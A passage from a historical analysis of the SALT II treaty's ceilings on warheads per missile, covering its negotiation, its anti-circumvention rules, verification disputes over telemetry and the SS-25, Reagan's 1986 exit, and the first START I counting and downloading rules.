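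Vance discussed the rule with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in Geneva that July. In his opening statement, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he welcomed the Soviet rule as a sign that both sides valued "fractionation limits". Fractionation means dividing a missile's throw-weight among more and smaller warheads. Vance asked each side to specify how many reentry vehicles it had tested on its existing missiles. He also proposed a maximum of ten on any new ICBM and fourteen on any new SLBM, the highest numbers either country had tested on each kind of missile.

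Gromyko replied the next day that a fractionation limit was a sound principle, but he would accept it only if the United States accepted Soviet positions on three other matters. These were the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber that some Americans thought could reach the United States, the timetable for reductions, and a limit on how many cruise missiles (small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead) one bomber could carry. Vance had already ruled out the limit on cruise missiles per bomber. Each government thus favoured limiting the load of the weapons in which the other was strong, and the final treaty limited the loads of both missiles and bombers. It limited each side to an average of 28 long-range cruise missiles per bomber equipped for them, and existing types of bomber to 20 each.

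The two sides had also disagreed about how many warheads a new ICBM should have. One Soviet proposal would have allowed each side only one new type, with a single warhead. Vance called this inequitable because the Soviet Union was already preparing such a missile, while the United States had no plan for one and wanted a new MIRVed missile. So the American government, which complained most about Soviet MIRVs, turned down a rule that would have held every new ICBM to one warhead. The Soviet proposal was also self-interested, since it would have blocked the MX and left all the SS-18s in their silos. The final treaty let each side choose whether its new ICBM would carry one warhead or several.

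SALT II limited the number of warheads per missile but not their accuracy, although accuracy did more to put silos at risk. Christman, an army officer who had served on the National Security Council staff, gave two reasons in his 1979 article *The Selling of SALT*. First, American satellites and listening posts could establish a missile's size, weight, number of stages and type of fuel, but they could not monitor the gyroscopes and computers that made it accurate. Second, the Soviets would have seen a freeze on accuracy as an attempt to keep them permanently behind. Christman supported the treaty but thought it came too late to make silos safe, since both countries already had the technology to threaten them. A limit on the number of warheads was easier to monitor, because each side could count them in the other's tests.

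### The ceilings in Article IV

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Article IV, as printed in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, sets four ceilings on reentry vehicles. Each applies to both flight tests and deployed missiles.

| Paragraph | Kind of missile | Most reentry vehicles allowed on one missile |
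|---|---|---|
| 10 | ICBM types already tested | The most that the type had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979 |
| 11 | The one new type of light ICBM allowed to each side | 10 |
| 12 | SLBMs | 14 |
| 13 | Ballistic missiles launched from aircraft | 10 |

The last of these was a precaution, because neither country had ballistic missiles on aircraft. A protocol to the treaty banned testing and deploying them until the end of 1981.

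For paragraph 10 to work, the two governments had to agree on what each type had carried in its tests. They wrote the numbers into a statement attached to the treaty:

| Country | Missile | Launched from | Most reentry vehicles tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minuteman III | Land | 7 |
| United States | Poseidon C-3 | Submarine | 14 |
| United States | Trident C-4 | Submarine | 7 |
| Soviet Union | SS-17 | Land | 4 |
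| Soviet Union | SS-19 | Land | 6 |
| Soviet Union | SS-18 | Land | 10 |
| Soviet Union | SS-N-18 | Submarine | 7 |

Of the seven numbers in the table, only the four for land-based missiles were ceilings. Any submarine missile could carry up to fourteen reentry vehicles, regardless of how many it had been tested with. In Geneva, Vance had asked for a freeze on each existing type of submarine missile as well, but the final text does not contain one.

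The Trident C-4 shows why this mattered. According to a footnote to the American documents, reprinted in *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics-United States; Salt II Treaty and Related Documents* (1979), the figure of seven includes only reentry vehicles that the missile actually released in tests. Counting simulated releases would have raised the figure to eight, the number the United States intended to deploy. A freeze at seven would have left every Trident missile one warhead short of that number. The common ceiling of fourteen allowed all eight, with room for six more.

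SALT II also limited each country's new light ICBM to the highest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a test by its 25th launch or its last test launch before deployment, whichever came first. A country that had tested its missile with no more than six by then could not go up to ten later.

The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. Under paragraph 10 alone, it could have put seven on each of its 550 Minuteman IIIs, raising their total from 1,650 warheads to 3,850 without building more missiles. In a common understanding attached to the treaty, the United States therefore stated that it had no plans to test or deploy the Minuteman III with more than three, and would not do so while the treaty lasted.

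This pledge removed 2,200 potential warheads, but the Soviet Union could not check it the way it could check the other ceilings. It could watch new American tests for a fourth reentry vehicle, but the United States had already flown seven on one missile and could probably have loaded four or five without another test. A satellite could not have seen the extra warheads inside a closed silo. The MIRV test ban proposed in 1970 had the same weakness.

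The freeze let the Soviet Union keep all the warheads it had chosen to put on each type of MIRVed ICBM. In the worked example of an attack on silos, a missile with three warheads could destroy more than one enemy missile on average, and every MIRVed ICBM in the table could still carry at least three. The treaty stopped the ratio from getting worse for existing missiles, but it didn't bring any of them back below the point at which firing first gave an advantage.

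### Closing the ways round

A government could easily evade a ceiling on reentry vehicles by preparing a missile to carry more and adding them later. The negotiators made this harder with several rules, most of them about flight tests, which American and Soviet radars and listening posts could follow. A test missile also radios measurements, called telemetry, back to its engineers, and the treaty banned encrypting telemetry when that would impede verification. This wording later caused a dispute over what counted as impeding.

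The Soviet Union could have used flight tests to practise releasing more warheads than the ceiling allowed. For example, it could have flown an SS-18 with ten reentry vehicles but had the bus that dispenses them go through twelve sets of manoeuvres for aiming and releasing a vehicle, with nothing released on the last two. Soviet engineers would have learned most of what they needed to deploy twelve. The treaty therefore counted every set of manoeuvres, whether or not the bus released anything, and after 1 May 1979 the number in a test could not exceed the missile's ceiling.

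The rule exempted decoys and other devices meant to confuse missile defences. A missile could release any number of them, as long as its manoeuvres for releasing them differed from those for releasing warheads. The other side would have had to judge from a distance whether the manoeuvres differed enough.

Lighter warheads offered another route. A missile's throw-weight T has to cover n reentry vehicles of weight w, plus the bus b and the decoys a:

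n × w + b + a = T, so n = (T − b − a) / w

SALT II barred each side from testing or deploying an existing type of MIRVed ICBM with reentry vehicles lighter than the lightest it had already tested on that type. A hypothetical missile with a throw-weight of 100 units, 20 of which go to the bus and decoys, can carry ten reentry vehicles of eight units each, or sixteen of five units each. If the lightest reentry vehicle already tested on it weighed eight units, the missile could carry an eleventh only if its designers made it more powerful or cut weight from the bus and decoys.

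This rule did not cover submarine missiles. It also did not cover the new light ICBM, which had not flown yet and so had no lightest warhead to compare later ones with.

A country could also have used single-warhead missiles to get round the treaty, because they did not count towards the ceilings on MIRVed launchers. Some single-warhead missiles carry a device that aims the warhead after the engines burn out, which is part of what a bus does. If such a missile flew with one small warhead and a large aiming device, its owner might later add more warheads, making it a MIRVed missile that had never been counted as one. The treaty required the single warhead on a missile of this kind to weigh at least half of the throw-weight, so adding a second warhead of the same weight would increase the throw-weight by at least half.

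The rule was looser for single-warhead missiles without an aiming device. The warhead had to weigh at least as much as the lightest one the same country had tested on any of its MIRVed ICBMs. The purpose was presumably to stop a country from using these missiles to develop lighter warheads for MIRVed ones.

A government might also have tried to escape a ceiling by renaming a modified missile, or by redesigning a missile and keeping its old name. The treaty therefore defined a new type by its physical characteristics. An ICBM was new if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than five percent from those of the missiles already tested, if it had a different number of stages, or if any stage changed between liquid and solid fuel. A modified SS-17 that stayed within these margins could still carry only four reentry vehicles. If it went outside them, it used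 up the one new type the Soviet Union was allowed.

In the invented example, five percent more throw-weight brings the total to 105 units. The bus and decoys leave 85 of those, enough for ten reentry vehicles of eight units each but not eleven. Together, the five percent rule and the minimum weight thus prevented an extra warhead in this case, although a missile that started with a little unused capacity might still have gained room for one.

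The treaty made an exception for removing reentry vehicles or decoys, along with some of the fuel that the bus no longer needed, even if this made the missile more than five percent lighter. A country could also put them back. But a country gained nothing under the treaty's limits by taking warheads off, because a MIRVed missile with fewer warheads counted the same toward the launcher ceilings as one with a full load.

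The United States had wanted a stricter definition, and in Geneva Vance asked for restrictions on changes to individual stages and to the bus. The final definition omits the size of the individual stages and the design of the bus, though it includes the weight of the bus in the throw-weight. The rules therefore limited the number of warheads on an SS-18 but did almost nothing to limit their accuracy, because Soviet engineers could install a better guidance system and the missile would still count as an existing type.

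### Warheads multiplied by launchers

Article IV limited how many warheads each missile could carry, and Article V limited the number of launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. SALT II set no ceiling on total warheads, so the total it allowed must be calculated from both articles.

Article V set three ceilings, each inside the one above it:

| What counted | Ceiling for each side |
|---|---|
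| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs and SLBMs, MIRVed missiles on aircraft, and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| The same without the bombers | 1,200 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs alone | 820 |

The limit of 1,320 came from Vladivostok, but the treaty extended it to bombers with cruise missiles. The treaty also added the ceilings of 1,200 and 820. The ceiling of 820 is the most relevant to crisis stability, because it applied only to MIRVed missiles on land and so encouraged both sides to put any further MIRVs on submarines.

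By 1979 the Soviet Union had accepted the American counting method it had rejected in 1975. If a country had flown a type of missile even once with two or more independently aimed reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. The Soviets had also tested the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 with single warheads, but those versions still counted toward the ceiling. If a launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of its type counted as a MIRV launcher, except those used only for testing and training. The governments agreed to count every ICBM launcher in two Soviet missile areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as a MIRV launcher, so nobody had to work out what was in each silo.

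These rules are a form of attribution, in which a treaty assigns a property to all missiles of one type so that inspectors do not have to examine each missile. SALT II needed them because it did not provide for inspectors. The rules disadvantaged any government that wanted some missiles of a type to carry one warhead and others to carry several.

The Soviet Union had 308 silos for heavy missiles, and the treaty prohibited building new silos or converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones. With ten warheads on each of 308 SS-18s, the Soviet Union could have 3,080 warheads on heavy missiles. Raising the ceiling by one warhead per missile would have allowed another 308. The freeze on fractionation mattered most for the SS-18 because it had the most throw-weight to divide among warheads.

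The rest of the 820 launchers left plenty of room for growth:

| Possible land-based MIRVed force | Calculation | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet: SS-18s and SS-19s | 308 × 10 + 512 × 6 | 6,152 |
| Soviet: SS-18s and the new light ICBM | 308 × 10 + 512 × 10 | 8,200 |
| American: Minuteman IIIs only | 820 × 3 | 2,460 |
| American: the existing 550 Minuteman IIIs and the new light ICBM | 550 × 3 + 270 × 10 | 4,350 |

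Each of these forces uses all 820 launchers, which the treaty let either side reach by converting silos that held missiles without MIRVs. The forces are examples of what the rules allowed, not forecasts of what either country would build. They show how much the exception for a new missile weakened the freeze. The Soviet Union could not put a seventh warhead on an SS-19, but it could replace the SS-19 with a new light missile that carried ten. The United States had promised to keep the Minuteman III at three warheads, but it could deploy the ten-warhead MX alongside it.

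Both countries were also well below the ceilings on MIRVed launchers when they signed. The data attached to the treaty give these figures for 18 June 1979:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 608 | 820 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs and SLBMs | 1,046 | 752 | 1,200 |
| All ICBM and SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 | 2,400, then 2,250 |

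The treaty required reductions only in the last row. To reach 2,250 by the end of 1981, the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle 254 launchers or bombers, and the United States 33. But each side could choose which to give up, and the obvious candidates were launchers for old missiles with one warhead. The Soviet Union could have dismantled 254 of those and still converted 212 other ICBM launchers to MIRVed missiles, ending with fewer launchers and far more warheads.

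SALT II allowed ten warheads on each Soviet SS-18 but banned the SS-16, a light ICBM that had flown with only one reentry vehicle, because of problems with counting. The SS-16 seemed to share parts with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the treaty did not limit, and the United States feared it would be unable to tell the two apart once the Soviets deployed them. The Soviet Union therefore agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16 while the treaty lasted.

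## What the SALT II ceiling did between 1979 and 1986

Neither country ratified SALT II. Carter sent it to the Senate on 22 June 1979, and two committees held long hearings. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate. The Soviet government had decided not to ratify until it knew what the Americans would do.

The limits survived as promises by the two governments. In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev said much the same. Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan, did not intend to ratify the treaty, but in May 1982 he promised not to undercut it if Moscow showed equal restraint. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* describes what remained as a political obligation. Even with these promises, the Soviet Union never made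 the one reduction the treaty required, to 2,250 launchers and bombers.

### Watching the test flights

SALT II gave neither side a right to inspect, so each monitored the other's missile tests from a distance. The treaty named the test ranges as Tyuratam and Plesetsk in the Soviet Union, and Cape Canaveral and a site near Santa Maria, California, in the United States. Satellites photographed the ranges, radars on land and on ships tracked the reentry vehicles as they separated and fell, and antennas picked up telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test.

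Radar was enough to count the warheads a missile released, but weighing them was harder. A missile's acceleration depends on its thrust and its mass. If telemetry shows the thrust and how much fuel has burned, an analyst who also knows the acceleration can work out the remaining mass, and from that estimate the throw-weight. Telemetry could also help show whether the bus had made the maneuvers for releasing a warhead without releasing one. The treaty counted those maneuvers as a release.

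The treaty required advance notice of some launches, but it exempted single launches that stayed within a country's own territory. This favoured the Soviet Union, which was large enough to test ICBMs inside its borders, whereas American test missiles came down in the ocean or on distant islands.

None of this could show what was in a particular silo, so the treaty counted missiles and launchers by type. An analyst who had identified the type did not need to see the warheads. A launcher converted after the treaty took effect also had to look different from outside if it held MIRVed missiles, though work already under way was exempt. The Soviet Union agreed to count every ICBM launcher at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, as a MIRV launcher, giving up the chance to count some as single-warhead launchers.

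Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body the two governments had set up in 1972. It could discuss a suspected violation but had no power to rule on one.

### The dispute over encrypted telemetry

The treaty let each country transmit telemetry from its tests in any form, including encrypted, but neither could deliberately deny the other side information "whenever such denial impedes verification". The text, as printed by the American Presidency Project, does not list the measurements needed for verification or specify who would decide.

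The United States had a reason to leave the rule vague. Listing the radio channels it needed would have revealed which ones it could intercept and interpret. Soviet engineers could then have encrypted the rest or changed the channels. But without a list, the Soviet Union could encrypt most of its data and maintain that the unencrypted part was enough.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration formally charged that Soviet encryption broke the Soviet promise to observe the treaty. Four days later Moscow replied with its own charges, including that the new American missiles in Europe circumvented SALT II. By December 1985 the American complaint centred on the SS-25 missile. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive that the government later released in part, calls the encryption of SS-25 tests an example of deliberately impeding verification.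 The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, which argued against continued American observance, added that the Soviet Union also used camouflage and jammed American collection equipment.

The charge is credible, though the treaty's vague wording makes a violation hard to prove. Encryption interfered much less with verifying the ceiling on warheads than with verifying the related rules, because a radar can count ten reentry vehicles whether or not the missile's signals are encrypted. The minimum weight for each warhead and the five percent limit on changes to a missile depended on weights that were hard to estimate without telemetry.

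### The SS-25

The five percent limit led to the most serious dispute over SALT II. Each country could test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. According to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press article from the time, the Carter administration had first proposed banning all new types. The compromise let the United States build the MX and let the Soviet Union choose between a new missile with several warheads and one with a single warhead.

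The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of building two new types of intercontinental missile, when SALT II allowed one. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24, which carried ten warheads and first flew in October 1982, as its one new type. Early in 1983 it began testing the SS-25, a smaller, road-mobile missile with one warhead. A declassified paper published by the U.S. State Department records the Soviet position that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s.

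The United States objected that the two missiles differed in throw-weight by far more than five percent. Gertz (1986), a newspaper account of the administration's findings, reported an estimate, based on more than 20 flight tests, that the SS-25's payload was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's.

The White House added a second charge in case the Soviet explanation was true. On certain single-warhead missiles, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, and this rule covered types that had flown before May 1979. The White House argued in its directive that if the SS-25 really was a kind of SS-13, its warhead was too light. By this argument, the Soviet Union was in violation whichever way it classified the missile.

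In June 1985 the official Soviet news agency, Tass, called the American charges "mythical" and said that no second new type existed. In October the U.S. defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, announced that the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-25 and called this an "unquestionable violation". A Soviet Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that the Soviet Union had made no deployment that could be considered a breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*.

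Outside experts were divided. The Federation of American Scientists argued in March 1984 that "few, if any, of the alleged violations can be proven", because of the treaty's ambiguities and the weak American evidence. An American official quoted in The Press' *Arms experts fault report* (1985) dismissed the administration's public report as a political document that did not give a balanced picture.

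Later evidence supports the American position on the SS-25. In the data attached to the START I treaty of 1991, the Soviet Union declared a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25. The SS-25's figure is two thirds higher, and SALT II allowed a difference of only five percent. The two treaties did not define throw-weight in exactly the same way, but the definitions would have to account for almost the whole gap for the Soviet claim to hold. The figures do not settle the charge about the half-of-throw-weight rule, because they do not give the weight of the warhead alone.

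The negotiators had made this dispute more likely by recording an agreed number of warheads for each type of MIRVed missile but no agreed throw-weight for any missile. The five percent rule therefore had no common baseline, and each government could compare the SS-25 with its own throw-weight figure for a missile first flown in the 1960s.

By the reasoning behind the warhead ceiling, though, the SS-25 was one of the least dangerous missiles the Soviet Union could have added. It carried one warhead, like the small missile the Scowcroft Commission recommended for the United States, and it was hard to find when it was on the road. The SS-24, which was legal, carried ten warheads. The rule against new types was written to slow modernisation in general and took no account of whether a new missile would make a first strike more or less attractive.

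### Reagan's decision of 1986

In 1985 Reagan had a missile submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, dismantled to stay within the SALT II limits when a new one went to sea. He presented this as a last chance for Moscow to correct its violations. The treaty, which never entered into force, would have expired on 31 December 1985, but Reagan continued to observe it for a few more months.

On 27 May 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would in future base its force planning on the Soviet threat, "not on standards contained in the SALT structure". In *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1986) cited the SS-25, the encrypted telemetry, and a radar at Krasnoyarsk that he said broke the 1972 ABM Treaty. In a later order, published as the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he pointed to four reports to Congress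 on Soviet noncompliance and the harm it did to American security.

In the statement, Reagan also objected to the treaty itself, and full Soviet compliance would not have answered this objection. He called the treaty "fundamentally flawed" because it allowed each country to build up to 820 MIRVed ICBMs when the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 600. He said the number of Soviet ballistic missile warheads had grown from about 7,000 to over 9,000 since the signing and would keep growing within the limits.

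He also said, wrongly, that the treaty limited launchers but not the warheads on the missiles; Article IV limited the warheads on each missile. But his figures show that this limit did little to hold down the total. Over those seven years the Soviet Union went from 752 launchers for MIRVed missiles to within a few of the permitted 1,200. About 450 more launchers, each adding a net four or five warheads, would account for the whole increase, even if no existing type of missile carried more warheads than before.

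That November, the United States exceeded the ceiling of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles and bombers with cruise missiles. It had already reached the ceiling, so to stay within it, the United States would have had to dismantle something else for any further bomber it added. The Los Angeles Times' *SALT Violation Will Hurt Talks, Kremlin Asserts* appeared on the day the Air Force was due to deploy its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles. The Soviet Union protested, but soon announced that it would keep to the limits for the time being. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States was 61 over the ceiling by the end of 1989, while the Soviet Union remained within all three ceilings on MIRVed weapons.

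The American exit from SALT II did not affect the limit on warheads per missile. The United States also stayed within the lower ceilings on MIRVed ICBMs and submarine missiles, partly because Congress insisted, although Reagan strongly opposed doing so.

### Did any missile exceed its ceiling?

There is no good evidence that either country deployed a missile with more warheads than SALT II allowed. The White House directive of December 1985 lists every charge the administration was prepared to make about the treaty, including small ones about bomber production, and the released text contains no charge that the Soviet Union overloaded a missile. Censors removed parts of the directive, and a separate document covers one finding about a submarine missile. But Reagan did not mention an overloaded SS-18 in his statement five months later, when he would have had every reason to do so.

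The Soviet declarations of 1991 also support this. They attribute four warheads to the SS-17, six to the SS-19 and ten to the SS-18, the same numbers as in the 1979 treaty.

How much this restraint mattered depends on how many warheads the missiles could otherwise have carried. In a June 1979 Congressional Budget Office paper, *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, Soule and Davison (1979) calculated that the whole Soviet force of 820 MIRVed ICBMs would carry 5,928 warheads at existing loads. If the Soviet Union fitted more and smaller warheads, of about 200 kilotons each, the same missiles could carry about 15,000, an average of 18 per missile instead of seven.

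The SS-18 would have carried more than an equal share of the warheads because it was much larger than the other missiles. The total of 5,928 warheads fits a force of 308 SS-18s, 400 SS-19s and 112 SS-17s. Dividing the 15,000 warheads among these missiles in proportion to the throw-weights the Soviet Union declared in 1991 gives each SS-18 about 28. This rough calculation makes thirty a reasonable figure for an SS-18 without the ceiling.

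### Enough for the silos

Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator and one of the treaty's leading opponents, argued that the ceiling came too late to protect American missiles. The United States had 1,054 ICBM silos. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 2,108 warheads, which 211 SS-18s could deliver at ten apiece. The Soviet Union would still have had 97 SS-18s, with 970 warheads, and all its other missiles. Rowny made a related complaint, that the Soviet Union had about 6,000 ICBM warheads to America's 2,000.

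This arithmetic is correct, and tripling the number of warheads on each SS-18 would have changed little. The attacker would have needed 71 missiles for the silos instead of 211. It would have had more missiles in reserve, but no additional silos to destroy.

Smaller warheads are also less effective against a hard target. By the formula in the first section, cutting a warhead's explosive power to a third, with no change in accuracy, lowers its chance of destroying a silo from 80 percent to about 54 percent. The chance that a pair destroys the silo falls from 96 percent to 79 percent. Ten large warheads on a missile were already close to what a Soviet planner would want for an attack on silos.

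Nitze's conclusion assumes that Soviet warheads were accurate enough to destroy the silos, and Podvig found that American analysts had overestimated their accuracy. But if they were not accurate enough, the silos were safe because the warheads were inaccurate, and the treaty did not limit accuracy.

### Hiding missiles among shelters

Defenders of the ceiling had a different use for it, which was to help protect the planned MX missiles. The Carter administration planned to build 4,600 shelters in the western desert and secretly move 200 missiles among them, with 23 shelters for each missile. An attacker who did not know which shelters were occupied would have to aim at all of them, so the plan worked only if the Soviet Union had a limited number of warheads.

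The table shows an attack by all 308 SS-18s, assuming that each warhead, whatever its size, has an 80 percent chance of destroying a shelter and that each MX carries ten warheads.

| | Ten warheads per SS-18 | Thirty warheads per SS-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet warheads | 3,080 | 9,240 |
| Shelters attacked | 3,080 once, 1,520 not at all | all 4,600 twice |
| MX missiles that survive | about 93 | 8 |
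| American warheads that survive | about 930 | 80 |

With the ceiling, the attacker uses up its entire heavy missile force and nearly half of the MX missiles survive, but almost none survive if each heavy missile carries thirty warheads. If the smaller warheads were only 54 percent effective, about 43 MX missiles would survive the thirty-warhead attack, still fewer than half as many as under the ceiling.

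The United States could have answered more warheads with more shelters, at a price. Soule and Davison worked out what it would cost to be sure of 1,000 surviving warheads against different Soviet forces:

| Soviet MIRVed ICBM force | Warheads | American cost (billions of 1980 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 550 missiles, existing loads | 3,900 | 27 |
| 820 missiles, existing loads | 5,928 | 35 |
| 820 missiles, with a new ten-warhead type | 8,200 | 41 |
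| 1,400 missiles, existing loads | 9,100 | 45 |
| 820 missiles, more and smaller warheads | 15,000 | 48 |
| 1,400 missiles, more and smaller warheads | 23,000 | 63 |

On these figures, holding 820 Soviet missiles to their existing warhead loads saved the United States $13 billion. That is more than the $10 billion saved by holding the Soviet Union to 820 missiles instead of 1,400, if the loads stayed the same. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), written for Congress, similarly concluded that the shelter plan put "a very high premium" on limiting Soviet warheads.

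This is a much better argument for the ceiling than any its supporters could make about silos, but SALT II did not protect the shelters enough. The Soviet Union could have replaced its SS-17s and SS-19s with the new ten-warhead missile and stayed within the treaty. Its 8,200 warheads, aimed at 4,600 shelters, would have left about 15 MX missiles intact. The treaty also did not limit how many spare missiles a country could make and store. Soule and Davison estimated that 4,500 unexpected warheads would force the United States to increase its shelters from 5,500 to 11,000.

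The treaty was also due to expire at the end of 1985, but the shelters would not have been complete until about 1990. The ceiling could still have helped after the treaty expired. If the Soviet Union had kept to it until then, it would have had to start testing missiles with more warheads from the beginning, and American radars could have observed the tests. But lasting protection required a new treaty, and the two governments disagreed about whether SALT II allowed the shelters. The Soviet government considered each shelter a new fixed launcher, which SALT II banned. The American government replied that a shelter could not launch anything without equipment that moved with the missile.

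Reagan cancelled the shelters in October 1981, and the first MX missiles went into old Minuteman silos instead. The ceiling stayed in place for years afterward, even though the shelter plan had given it most of its military value.

### Why the numbers stayed where they were

The American record is the clearest test of whether the ceiling caused the restraint, because the United States stopped observing SALT II and the Soviet Union did not. The Air Force had designed the MX to carry twelve warheads if the limit of ten did not hold. It began deploying the missile with ten at the end of 1986 and kept it at ten after the limits no longer applied. The Minuteman III had flown with seven warheads but continued to carry three. American planners evidently had reasons other than the ceiling not to put more warheads on these missiles, though the ceiling may have influenced the design of the MX before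 1986.

The Soviet case is harder to judge because Moscow kept observing the limits, so it is unclear what it would have done without them. Once the United States dropped the shelter plan, Moscow had little reason to put more warheads on the SS-18. The existing load was ample for attacking the silos, and smaller warheads would have been less effective against them. Moscow also gave up almost nothing by accepting the ceiling, which was set at the number it had already tested. If the United States had built 4,600 shelters, Moscow would have been much more tempted to put twenty or thirty warheads on each SS-18, and the ceiling would have been seriously tested for the first time.

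The ceiling's most likely effect was to discourage the Soviet Union from testing the SS-18 with more than ten warheads. To have the option of a heavier load, the Soviets would have had to flight-test it, and radars would have detected the extra warheads. Soule and Davison had warned in 1979 that after a series of such tests it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to verify that the heavier version had not been deployed. That problem had defeated the proposals to ban MIRVs in 1970. It did not arise again for the SS-18, and the two governments could start from an agreed figure of ten warheads per missile when they began negotiating reductions.

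## START I: counting warheads by inspection and taking them off missiles

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in Moscow on 31 July 1991, after nine years of negotiation. The treaty limited each country's total warheads, whereas SALT II had limited launchers and the number of warheads on each missile. It also let each country send inspectors to count the warheads on the other's missiles. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, and in May 1992 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a protocol in Lisbon to take over its obligations under the treaty. START I entered into force in December 1994 and allowed seven years for the reductions.

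The US government's official commentary, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, gives the starting position:

| | United States, September 1990 | Soviet Union, September 1990 | Limit for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| Warheads on all of these | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ICBMs and SLBMs | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,900 |
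| Heavy ICBMs | 0 | 308 | 154 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 0 | 3,080 | 1,540 |
| Throw-weight, in metric tons | 2,361 | 6,626 | 3,600 |

### How the treaty counted

According to the commentary, a warhead in START I is "a unit of account", and the physical object is the reentry vehicle. The treaty assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and counted every deployed missile of that type as carrying that number, regardless of how many it actually carried. SALT II had used this kind of attribution mainly to decide which launchers counted as MIRVed. START I used it to add up warheads, so 50 MX missiles with ten warheads each counted as 500 warheads. A silo still counted as containing a missile while its missile was away for repair.

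For missile types already in service, the two governments listed a warhead number for each in a database attached to the treaty. They had settled almost all of these numbers at a summit in Washington in December 1987. Neither country could test or deploy a missile with more reentry vehicles than the number listed for its type, or raise that number later. No missile could carry more than ten, whereas SALT II had allowed fourteen on submarine-launched missiles.

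A new type had no agreed number, so the treaty used the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test. As under SALT II, the maneuvers for releasing a warhead counted even if the missile released nothing. But a country could still have tested a powerful new missile with two warheads, declared it a two-warhead missile, and kept the spare capacity for later. The US State Department's *START Treaty* contains a rule against this. If T is the missile's throw-weight and w is the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, the number of warheads attributed to it could not be lower than:

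0.4 × T / w, rounded down

The commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and reentry vehicles of 100 kilograms each. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 440 kilograms, enough for 4.4 reentry vehicles, so the missile counted as at least four warheads even if it had flown with only two. Modern missiles devote about half of their throw-weight to reentry vehicles, which would let the same missile carry five. The Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its designs were less efficient and might otherwise have counted as carrying more warheads than they could lift. This concession left a little capacity uncounted on efficient missiles.

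The treaty counted warheads on bombers much less exactly. It counted each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range cruise missiles as ten warheads, although it allowed each to carry twenty, and counted a bomber without such missiles as one. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee estimated that the United States could therefore keep about 8,500 actual warheads under a limit of 6,000, and the Soviet Union about 6,500.

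### Taking warheads off

Each side had to remove thousands of missile warheads from the count. It could scrap whole missiles or download them, which means leaving them in place with fewer warheads. Downloading is cheaper, and it makes a missile in a silo a less valuable target. But the missile keeps its throw-weight, and the warheads still exist. *START I*, another part of the official commentary, notes that the treaty did not restrict what a country did with reentry vehicles it took off missiles, so it could store them and put them back later.

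START I required the Soviet Union to cut 4,516 missile warheads from its count. If the treaty had allowed unlimited downloading, the Soviets could have made much of that cut by removing warheads from missiles, and a later government could have put them back without building a silo or a submarine. Suddenly expanding a force like this is called "breaking out" of a treaty. The threat of breakout could also damage crisis stability, because each government might hurry to reload if it thought the other was about to.

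The negotiators therefore rationed downloading. Each country could take credit for no more than 1,250 removed warheads at any one time, about a quarter of the 4,900 it could have on missiles. The rules differed by type:

| | Minuteman III (US) | SS-N-18 (Soviet) | Up to two other existing types on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 3 | 7 | Various |
| Most warheads off one missile | 2 (it must keep one) | 4 | 4 |
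| Ceiling within the 1,250 | None | None | 500 |
| Platform that holds the warheads | Destroy and replace after any reduction | Soviet Union said it had already destroyed the old ones | Destroy and replace if more than two warheads come off |

The platform is the mounting that holds the reentry vehicles. If a country takes four warheads off a seven-warhead platform and leaves the platform in place, technicians can refill the four empty positions. If it installs a platform with only three positions instead, it has to build and fit a larger one before it can reload. The treaty let a country keep the old platform when it removed one or two warheads per missile, but not when it removed three or four.

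The negotiators also worried about missiles of the same type carrying different numbers of warheads. If a base had some Minuteman IIIs with three warheads and others with one, and inspectors found three where they expected one, their hosts could reply that this was one of the three-warhead missiles. So the treaty did not let a base mix the two. For submarine missiles, all bases on the same ocean had to use the same number of warheads per missile of a given type.

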